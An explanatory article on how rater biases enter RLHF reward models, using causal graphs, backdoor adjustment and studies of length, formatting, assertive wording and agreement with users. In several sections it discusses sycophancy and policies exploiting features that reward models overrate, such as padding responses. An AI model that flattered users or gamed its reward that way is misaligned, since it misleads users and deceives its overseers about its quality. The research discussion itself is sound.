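# Confounding in human preference labels: causal graphs of rater bias in RLHF reward models

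## How preference labels train a model, and the causal terms needed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. A person, called the rater, sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The recorded choice is a preference label. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these labels, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents it as a way to solve problems that are hard to specify. For example, most people can compare two replies to someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation, even though hardly anyone could write down the rule for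 a good one.

The method's success depends on the labels. Anything that regularly influences raters' choices can end up in the reward model, whether or not the developers wanted it there. To work out what the labels measure, several research groups have borrowed causal graphs, or diagrams of what causes what, from statistics.

### The three steps of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives the standard account of the pipeline, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that people had written, so that it would answer questions and follow instructions. Three more steps followed.

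1. **Collect comparisons.** A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one sitting gave many comparisons. The training set covered 33,000 prompts.
2. **Fit a reward model.** The team took a language model, removed its last layer and trained it to put out a single number for a prompt and a response. The number should be higher for the response that raters preferred.
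3. **Train the policy.** The policy is the language model that will eventually serve users. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The last step includes a brake. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, r for the reward model's score, π for the policy and π₀ for the model it started from. The training then maximises

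average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a policy that chases the score too hard finds responses that the reward model overrates. The penalty limits how far the policy travels. It has no means of telling an improvement from a trick, since both cost the same if they lie equally far from the start.

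The method became well known because raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Raters who had produced none of the training data shared this preference. That is good evidence that the model had learned more than the quirks of 40 individuals, but it can't rule out a habit that most raters share, because the same habit would shape both the training labels and the final evaluation. The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

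According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely run the three-step pipeline just once, and developers keep updating the preference data and reward models. Lambert now treats RLHF as one part of a larger set of post-training methods, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This leaves RLHF largely with style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, where it is especially difficult to tell whether a feature makes a response better or only more pleasing.

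### The Bradley-Terry model

A label records a choice and a reward model puts out a number, so the training needs a rule connecting the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

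The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a value close to 1. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 1.0. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chose B. Training changes the scores more in the second case, and it raises B's score relative to A's.

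If 73 of 100 raters choose response A over response B, the opposing pulls on the reward gap balance when the gap is almost exactly 1. If 88 choose A, they balance near 2. The fitted gap is therefore the vote share on another scale, and it is the same whether the extra fifteen raters saw a better answer or just a longer one. Real datasets rarely have 100 votes on one pair, and often only one person scores each pair, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. The reward model has to pool evidence across similar pairs, so it rewards whatever features the winning responses tend to share.

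The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The same holds for any bonus f(x) that depends only on the prompt, because both responses receive it and it cancels in the subtraction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this and also proves that such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, since every response to a given prompt receives the same bonus. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift their scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

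So a score of 3 for a sonnet can't be compared with a score of 1 for an answer about tax. Labels carry information about differences between responses to the same prompt, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that even those differences can be recovered only under certain conditions on how the data were generated. The prompt's effect does not cancel when it changes what raters want from a response. Their example is conciseness, which raters want more of in a summary than in creative writing.

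### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives an everyday one with four variables. Income affects how people eat and how much they exercise, and both of these affect what they weigh:

income → diet → weight
income → exercise → weight

Missing arrows are also claims. The graph has no arrow between diet and exercise, which means assuming that changing what someone eats does not affect how much they exercise. Such assumptions come from the person who draws the graph rather than from the data.

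Income is a **confounder** of diet and exercise because it affects both. People who eat well also tend to exercise more, although neither habit causes the other. Diet is a **mediator** between income and weight because part of income's effect on weight passes through diet. Holding a mediator fixed hides the part of the effect that passes through it. In Glymour's example, exercise prevents heart attacks partly by lowering cholesterol, so a study that compares only people with equal cholesterol will underestimate the benefit of exercise.

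Weight is a **collider**, a variable at which two arrows meet. According to the graph, diet and exercise are unrelated among people with the same income. But among those who also weigh 70 kilograms, someone who never exercises probably eats lightly, or they would weigh more. Selecting on weight has created a correlation between diet and exercise, whereas holding a confounder fixed removes the correlation it causes. Glymour reports a real case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when severe cases and healthcare workers were both overrepresented in testing data. Within that sample, working in healthcare seemed to protect people against severe disease.

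A path is any sequence of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives the exact rule for when a path transmits correlation. A set of variables Z **blocks** a path in either of two cases:

- the path passes through some variable in Z that is not a collider on that path; or
- the path passes through a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in Z.

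If Z blocks every path between two variables, Z **d-separates** them, and the graph implies that they are independent among cases with equal values of Z. When Z contains only income, it d-separates diet from exercise. The path through income is blocked because income is in Z, and the path through weight is blocked because weight is a collider that is not in Z. Adding weight to Z opens the path through weight.

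A **backdoor path** from a cause to an outcome is a path that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. An example for the effect of exercise on weight is exercise ← income → diet → weight. Because income affects both exercise and diet, people who exercise would differ in weight from those who don't even if exercise had no effect on weight.

### Observing and intervening

*The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) distinguishes observing a variable from intervening on it. Observing means looking only at the cases where the variable happens to have some value, written P(weight | exercise). Intervening means setting the value, which changes the system, and is written P(weight | do(exercise)). In the graph, an intervention removes every arrow that points into the variable. If a trial assigns exercise routines by coin toss, income no longer affects who exercises, so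 the backdoor path is gone and any remaining correlation between exercise and weight is the effect of exercise. If the trial assigns diets instead, the correlation between diet and exercise disappears.

A model that accurately predicts the rewards in its training records can still mislead an agent that uses it to choose actions. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) describes an agent that walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1 and hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, so always hugging earns 0.25 on average. Suppose a model is trained on the records of an agent that mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, and the records list only actions and rewards. The model will predict a reward close to 1 for hugging. The kind of bear is a confounder because it influenced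 both the action and the reward. If staying at home gave a reward of 0.6, an agent relying on this model would still go to the forest.

RLHF also uses records to guide action. Developers fit the reward model to responses that raters happened to see, then train the policy to choose features of new responses that raise the score. A correlation that is harmless when the reward model only predicts preferences can do damage when the policy uses it to raise the score.

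### The backdoor adjustment formula

Where nobody can run the experiment, observed data will sometimes do. Pearl's **backdoor criterion** states when. A set Z is sufficient for finding the effect of X on Y if it contains nothing downstream of X and blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. The effect is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z), summed over all values z

The formula takes the rate of the outcome at each level of Z among the cases with X = x, then averages these rates, weighting each level by its share of the whole population. For exercise and weight, Z can be income. It can also be diet, which lies further along the same backdoor path, so an analyst without income data may be able to use diet instead.

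Glymour's numerical example is a 1986 comparison of two kidney stone treatments, open surgery and a less invasive procedure called PCNL. The table shows how many treatments succeeded.

| | Open surgery | PCNL |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery did better on small stones and better on large ones, yet PCNL did better overall. Doctors had tended to give PCNL to patients with small stones, which are easier to clear, so stone size affected both the treatment and its success. Of the 700 patients 357 had small stones, a share of 0.51, and the other 0.49 had large ones. The formula gives

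open surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
PCNL: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

After adjustment, open surgery leads by about five percentage points, where the raw totals had put it nearly five behind.

The calculation requires some PCNL patients with large stones, because without them no formula could supply the 68.8%. This requirement, that every combination of the relevant features occurs in the data, is called overlap or positivity. The calculation also requires the right causal graph. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell consider a drug that works partly by changing blood pressure, which is measured after treatment. Blood pressure is then a mediator, so adjusting for it gives the wrong answer and the raw totals are correct. We can't tell which case applies from the numbers in a table without knowing how the data arose.

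Developers collect preference labels to measure quality, meaning how well a response serves the prompt by the standard they intend. Nobody observes quality directly, but Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RRM* that a rater's preference can also be caused by an artifact, a feature such as length that sways the choice without making the response better.

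## What raters reward besides quality

Liu and colleagues' claim that artifacts sway raters can be checked against the labels themselves. Researchers have done this by comparing the responses that raters chose with the ones they rejected, and many features differ between the two groups. It is much harder to say why. Suppose that raters usually choose instructions laid out as a numbered list over instructions in paragraphs. There are at least three possible explanations:

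- **A shortcut.** Checking whether the instructions work takes effort, so the rater treats the tidy layout as a sign that they do. With more time, or a way to check, the rater might choose differently.
- **A taste.** The rater finds lists easier to follow and would still choose one after careful thought.
- **A companion of quality.** The models that write lists also happen to write better instructions. The rater is responding to the instructions, and turning the losing response into a list would not save it.

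A reward model can learn to favour lists for three reasons, and each calls for a different response from developers. Raters may use lists as a shortcut for judging quality, which is a mistake. They may like lists for their own sake, a preference that may be worth serving if users share it. Or lists may tend to appear in responses with better instructions, in which case favouring them does no harm until the policy learns to produce lists without the better instructions.

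### Predicting choices from features

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. Each feature φ received a value of +1, 0 or −1, and the researchers fitted

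P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of named features in place of the gap between two scores. Each weight α estimates how far a feature shifts the choice when the other 22 are equal. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%. The 23 named features were enough to predict the labels about as well as the large model did, though the two models may have relied on different things.

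Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response raters preferred. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer a response. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, enough to move an even choice to 56%, which is equivalent to adding about 0.24 to the reward gap.

"When the other features are equal" covers only the features on the list, as GPT-4 judged them. If GPT-4 missed some factual errors, and responses that agreed with the user contained fewer of these errors, the formula would attribute some of the effect of accuracy to agreement.

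The researchers wrote the list, so it could not include features they hadn't thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found features automatically in seven datasets. They turned each response into a vector of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that described each difference using about four out of 32 recurring features. A language model named each feature from example pairs. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning when both responses had the same number of words.

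On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between responses from different models, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, though the rejected refusals were often correct because the requests were toxic. Other effects changed direction from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena users liked an informal tone, but raters in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested topics such as abortion and religion, disliked it. A developer who mixes these datasets therefore trains on labels that partly contradict each other.

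Movva and colleagues warn that their features may predict raters' choices without causing them. For example, in Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so the raters were apparently rejecting off-topic responses. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability in an answer to someone who had asked about it.

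In the same dataset, the preference for formatting looks more like a matter of taste. Using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 points on average, but raters differed more on this than on any other feature, and the researchers estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. They also fitted a separate formatting weight for each rater, using up to 16 of that rater's conversations, which slightly improved predictions of the rater's other choices. We'd expect such lasting differences if some people like lists and others don't. But they could also arise if some people habitually skim and lists suit skimming, so the result is only suggestive.

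### Agreement that is deserved

A good response agrees with a user who correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, so counting all agreement as flattery exaggerates the problem. To separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and score each response from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly agrees). In two checks covering 398 examples, the model matched human judgments of whether a response agreed inappropriately about 92% of the time.

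The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
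| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

These figures weaken the idea that raters simply like flattery. In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the gap was more than four times as large for valid factual claims as for invalid moral ones. Raters there probably rewarded agreement partly because it was correct. Correctness can't explain all of the reward, though, because the gap was just as large for contested moral claims, where neither side is plainly correct.

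In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, users favoured agreement most when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter, which accuracy can't explain. They were voting on answers to their own prompts, so they may have had a taste for hearing that they were right, or they may have used agreement as a shortcut and not noticed that they were wrong. The votes alone fit both explanations. The gaps are also not adjusted for length or warmth, which may go along with agreement.

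### Length in HH-RLHF

Length is the artifact people mention most often, but in some data its average effect is tiny. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that chosen texts in HH-RLHF averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of fewer than three words. Positive sentiment and polite phrases also had almost no correlation with which text was chosen.

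The two averages probably include the conversation before the responses, since the sample rows that Oprea and Bâra print are whole dialogues. If so, the shared text doesn't affect the 16-character difference, but it makes that difference look smaller in proportion than it is. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured the responses separately in a sample of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the same dataset. The chosen responses averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130, a difference of about 9%.

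The full dataset also contains harmlessness comparisons, where a short refusal may beat a long, dangerous answer. If longer responses win in one part of the dataset and lose in the other, the average length gap between chosen and rejected responses can be close to zero even though length predicts the choice in both parts. The average gap also doesn't measure how often the longer response wins, because a few very long rejected responses can offset many chosen responses that are only slightly longer than their alternatives.

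Length bias in HH-RLHF looks modest on average, but that doesn't show it is modest in other datasets, which have different raters, prompts and responses. Movva and colleagues held length constant because earlier work had found a preference for longer responses in many datasets. When they dropped this control, features resembling length were among those that predicted which response raters chose.

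### Errors that assertive wording hides

A researcher needs to know the right answer to show that a rater took a shortcut. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, while another group scored the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Raters may have cared little about accuracy or failed to notice the errors.

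In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or with caution and uncertainty, and showed crowdworkers only the responses. The researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the wording was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The tone biased their judgment of whether a response contained a factual error. A preference for confident prose can't easily explain this, because that question has a right answer.

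The experiment did not isolate tone perfectly. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer statements that could be wrong, and the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues removed the refusals before comparing error rates. Measuring each group against expert labels for the same kind of response also helps, because it accounts for real changes in accuracy. But the experts were the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

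Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell from this whether assertive responses are better or whether good responses strike people as assertive.

Asking raters about specific errors doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad overall impression of the response apparently affected their factuality ratings.

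Sharma and colleagues ran a related test with 266 misconceptions. Without internet access or other fact-checking tools, crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and one that agreed with it persuasively. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Difficulty in checking the facts is the more natural explanation, because the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions and so weren't rewarding agreement with their own opinions.

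The agreeing responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 samples. The test therefore shows more about how raters cope with skilled persuasion than about how often ordinary responses mislead them.

### What raters read before choosing

De Langis and colleagues recorded which words raters looked at. They recruited 300 people to judge ten pairs each, with three people judging each pair. The screen blurred all the text, and participants revealed it by moving the mouse across it. Psychologists have found that these mouse records resemble eye-tracking data.

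Many participants chose before they had finished reading. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. Skipping seems to leave room for shortcuts, since a mistake in the last paragraph can't influence someone who never reaches it. But the decision may have caused the skipping, if people stopped reading a response once they saw it was worse.

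Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. Reading less did not make people disagree more, although raters who judge by the same shortcut would also agree. Returning to a response after leaving it was more common among raters who agreed, while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed.

Overall agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Participants matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Some participants complained that using the mouse slowed them down, so raters using an ordinary screen may read differently.

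### Judgments that do not repeat

A rater who uses a shortcut or follows a personal taste has a reason that should lead to the same judgment tomorrow. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many judgments lack such a reason. They draw on two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A **non-attitude** is a response from someone who has no opinion but has to answer. A **constructed preference** is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out.

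Researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where one person scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figures don't show how common inconsistency is.

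PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, gives a better idea of how often raters are inconsistent. It contains three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, and a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The rate ranged from 5% to 24% across the pairs and was lowest for a pair that almost everyone considered harmless, which suggests that people are more consistent when the case is clear.

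The best-known result comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they divided the variance of each person's scores for prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of randomly drawn scores from the same person. A higher ratio meant a less consistent rater. The more consistent raters, those below the median ratio, gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest.

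That percentage comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from consistent raters flipped the majority on 17 prompts, and drawing only from inconsistent raters flipped it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the percentage seems to add the two counts. Leaving out the inconsistent raters would by itself flip the majority on about 11% of prompts.

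The ratio is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency, because prompts on one theme can differ in how dangerous they are. A careful rater who gives a low score to a question about warning signs of self-harm and a high score to a request for methods will have a larger variance than someone who scores both at 90. The 13-point difference may therefore partly reflect that some raters distinguish between prompts while others rate a whole theme as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters by this ratio would produce a better reward model.

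All of these judgments are scores for single items, so they may not carry over to choices between two responses. The researchers acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct than answering an abstract question about one's preferences, and the more widely used preference datasets rarely include repeat judgments of the same response by the same person. Random inconsistency weakens the signal in the labels without favouring any feature, but inconsistency that follows wording or presentation adds a bias that more labels of the same kind won't remove.

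### Designs that can separate the explanations

Regressions on existing labels are good at finding features that may bias raters. But a feature may predict preference only because it is correlated with quality, and a regression can rule this out only as far as the researchers have measured quality and controlled for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues went further by sorting the labels by whether the user was right, which shows whether raters still reward agreement when the user is wrong. Neither method can tell whether raters use a feature as a shortcut for judging quality or simply like it.

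Expert answers to factual questions can reveal when raters rely on a shortcut, so Hosking and colleagues' second experiment is the most informative of these studies about shortcuts. But it measured judgments of errors, so it doesn't show how many overall preferences would change if raters noticed what they had missed.

Repeating a question helps to distinguish a lasting preference from an improvised answer. It doesn't show that the preference tracks quality, since a rater who always picks the longer response will give the same answer each time.

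A fuller design would have two stages. Researchers would first change one feature of a response, such as turning its paragraphs into a list, and have raters compare each version with the same competing response. If the raters' choices stay the same, the feature is only correlated with quality and doesn't influence them. If their choices change, the researchers would give the same raters more time and the means to check the facts. Raters who then lose the preference were probably using the feature as a shortcut for judging quality, while those who keep it more likely just like the feature.

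None of these studies carried out both stages or varied how much time raters had, so the role of time pressure remains a plausible guess. The first stage is also difficult because rewriting paragraphs as a list usually shortens them and drops the words that connect one step to the next, which may be part of what made the instructions good.

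## The causal graph of a preference label

A causal graph of a preference label can include an arrow from an artifact, such as list formatting, to the label. An experiment that turned a response's paragraphs into a list and checked whether raters changed their choices would test only that arrow. Several research groups have published graphs that contain this arrow or a similar one, but they disagree about where the artifact belongs and about whether a good reward model should predict the response that raters prefer or the response that is better.

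### Building the graph

Suppose a prompt asks how to descale a kettle, and a language model writes two responses. The prompt influenced both texts, so it has an arrow to each. One response serves the prompt better, and the size of its lead is the quality difference. This depends on the prompt as well as the responses, because perfect instructions for descaling a kettle are a poor answer to a question about tax. One response is also longer. That artifact difference depends only on the two texts, and anyone could measure it without seeing the prompt. The rater's choice may then depend on both differences:

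prompt → responses
prompt and responses → quality difference → label
responses → artifact difference → label

This is close to the graph in *RRM*, where Liu and colleagues call the quality difference the contextual signal and the artifact difference the context-free artifact. They assume that the probability of each label depends only on these two quantities, not on the rater's identity or anything else about the prompt or the texts.

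The last arrow, from the artifact difference to the label, is the spurious path. Liu and colleagues treat its existence as an open hypothesis. If the arrow is missing, the quality difference d-separates the artifact from the label, so among pairs with the same quality difference, knowing which response is longer would not help predict the choice. They also derive that the artifact and the label are independent given the two texts. For length, checking this independence doesn't test whether the arrow exists, because the two texts fix the length difference whether or not raters care about it.

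An arrow out of length needs care because changing a response's length also changes its text. A writer can pad the response, cut it or add information, and each edit may affect raters differently, so "the effect of length" has a clear meaning only for a specified edit.

### How an artifact comes to predict the label

Length can predict labels by three routes, and only one of them involves raters rewarding length itself.

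On that route, an arrow runs directly from the artifact to the label. A rater who uses length as a shortcut and one who enjoys long answers both produce this arrow, so we can't tell from the graph whether the label reflects a mistake or a preference.

Length may also accompany quality because the same language model produces both. If a stronger model writes longer answers, they will tend to win even when no rater cares about length:

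length ← generating model → quality → label

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case like this. A hidden variable, the user's engagement, affects both content quality and response length. The simulated preference is twice the content quality plus random noise, so length has no effect on it. An ordinary reward model still gives length a positive weight, so padding a response raises its score. This can happen whenever a reward model measures quality imperfectly, because length then supplies some of the missing information.

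Finally, length may affect completeness, which affects quality and therefore the label. For example, instructions that omit two of five necessary steps are shorter, but they don't work. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people typically rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes ask for a longer answer. The paper therefore leaves open whether the correlation between length and human preference should be zero.

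Editing responses can help separate the routes from length to preference. Padding a response with repetition should make raters more likely to prefer it only if they reward length itself. Adding missing steps should also make them more likely to prefer it if they favor longer responses for their quality.

### A worked example

Suppose the better response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. Suppose also that being better adds 1.0 to a response's log-odds of winning, and being longer adds 0.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability of winning to its probability of losing, the same scale as the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model.

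| | Share of pairs | Log-odds that the longer response wins | Longer response wins | Longer response wins if raters ignore length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 80% | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Longer response is worse | 20% | −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| All pairs | 100% | | 73.0% | 63.9% |

Raters pick the longer response 73.0% of the time. Without length bias, they would still pick it 63.9% of the time, because it is usually better. Length bias accounts for only 9.1 of the 23.0 percentage points above 50%.

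A reward model with length as its only input would make the same error. The log-odds of 73.0% are about 0.99, so the model would give length nearly twice its real weight of 0.5.

Splitting the pairs by whether the better response is longer or shorter fixes this. The better response wins with log-odds of 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 when it is longer and 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 when it is shorter. Half the sum of the two log-odds is 1.0, the weight of quality, and half their difference is 0.5, the weight of length. As with the kidney stones, the split blocks a backdoor path, which here runs from length through the generating model and quality to the label. The split requires someone to know which response is better, and it requires some pairs in which the better response is shorter.

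Developers could instead balance the dataset, so that the longer response is better in exactly half the pairs. The longer response then wins 59.8% of the time. Quality no longer helps it on average, so all of the remaining 9.8 points come from length bias. Balancing has removed the correlation between length and quality, but the raters still like length, and a reward model trained on their choices would still learn to reward it. (The log-odds of 59.8% are about 0.40, below the true 0.5, because averaging probabilities over two kinds of pair pulls the result towards an even split.)

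Real data can be far more lopsided than this. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge responses to 30 legal tasks, written by a language model instructed to produce three levels of quality. The intended better response was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and the lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time. Too few comparisons had a shorter intended better response to separate the effect of quality on the lawyers' choices from the effect of length.

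The researchers therefore made the missing pairs. They kept each excellent response and regenerated the weaker one, aiming to make it longer by as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 such pairs, whose original versions they had already judged. The excellent responses' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

These rates correspond to log-odds of about 0.86 and −0.25. The same arithmetic as in the worked example gives 0.30 for quality and 0.56 for length. The researchers, working in percentage points, attribute about 66% of the excellent responses' original advantage to length. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few lawyers, and anything from about 44% to 94% would fit the data.

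Even a precise estimate would mix the raters' preference for length with their preference for quality, because the longer version of the weaker response may contain more useful analysis, as the researchers point out. Regenerating the response may also have changed its quality in other ways. In the original comparisons, the better response won 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, which suggests that the lawyers were not judging by length alone.

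### Confounder or mediator

Papers on reward models often call length a confounder. Whether that is the right word depends on which effect is in question.

When we study how length affects the label, the generating model is a confounder because it affects both length and quality. When we study how the responses affect the label, length is a mediator because the responses determine their own length, and part of their effect on raters passes through it. A confounder of the responses' effect on the label would have to influence both which texts a rater sees and how the rater judges them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that confounding in this strict sense concerns who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. For example, a rater's expertise may shape both the prompts they write and the answers they like.

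The looser use of "confounding" dates from some of the earliest work. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) drew a causal graph with length as a "confounding factor". They suggested that length might be correlated with the other features of a response because they share a cause, or because annotators favour longer sentences. Only the first would be confounding, because annotators' preference for longer sentences is an ordinary causal effect of length on the label.

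The word matters because adjusting for a mediator removes part of a real effect, and someone has to decide whether that part is unwanted.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) made this decision openly in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, although they also call length a confounder in places. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model, standing in for a human rater, compares a language model's responses to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. The choice of language model affects response length, which affects the verdict, so they describe length as an "undesirable mediator". The **total effect** of switching to another language model includes the effects of everything that changes as a result, including length. They used a regression to estimate the **controlled direct effect**, which is the effect of switching models when both write responses of the same length.

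The total effect was easy to manipulate. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. With the length control, it won 41.9% and 51.6%. The control also raised the correlation between the benchmark's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, which are based on human preferences, from 0.94 to 0.98. But Dubois and colleagues list the assumption of equal length as a limitation, and a model that writes more because it explains more loses some of the credit for its explanations.

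With the weights from the worked example, a response that is both worse and shorter than its competitor has log-odds of winning of −1.5. Padding it until it is longer than the competitor raises the log-odds to −0.5, a gain of 1.0 that comes purely from length bias. If the writer instead makes the response both longer and better by adding the missing steps, its log-odds rise to +1.5, a total gain of 3.0. Developers want to remove the 1.0 and keep the other 2.0. A correction that removes everything associated with the extra length removes all 3.0, so the reward model no longer scores the complete instructions higher.

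Forcing the score to be uncorrelated with length causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on length, and the better response always scores exactly 1.0 higher. If the longer response is better in 80% of pairs, it leads by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. To bring that average to zero, a developer must deduct 0.6 from every longer response. The lead of a longer, better response then shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4, while that of a shorter, better response grows to 1.6. A longer response that originally led by only 0.5 would now lose. The correction has introduced a bias against long responses into a reward model that had no length bias.

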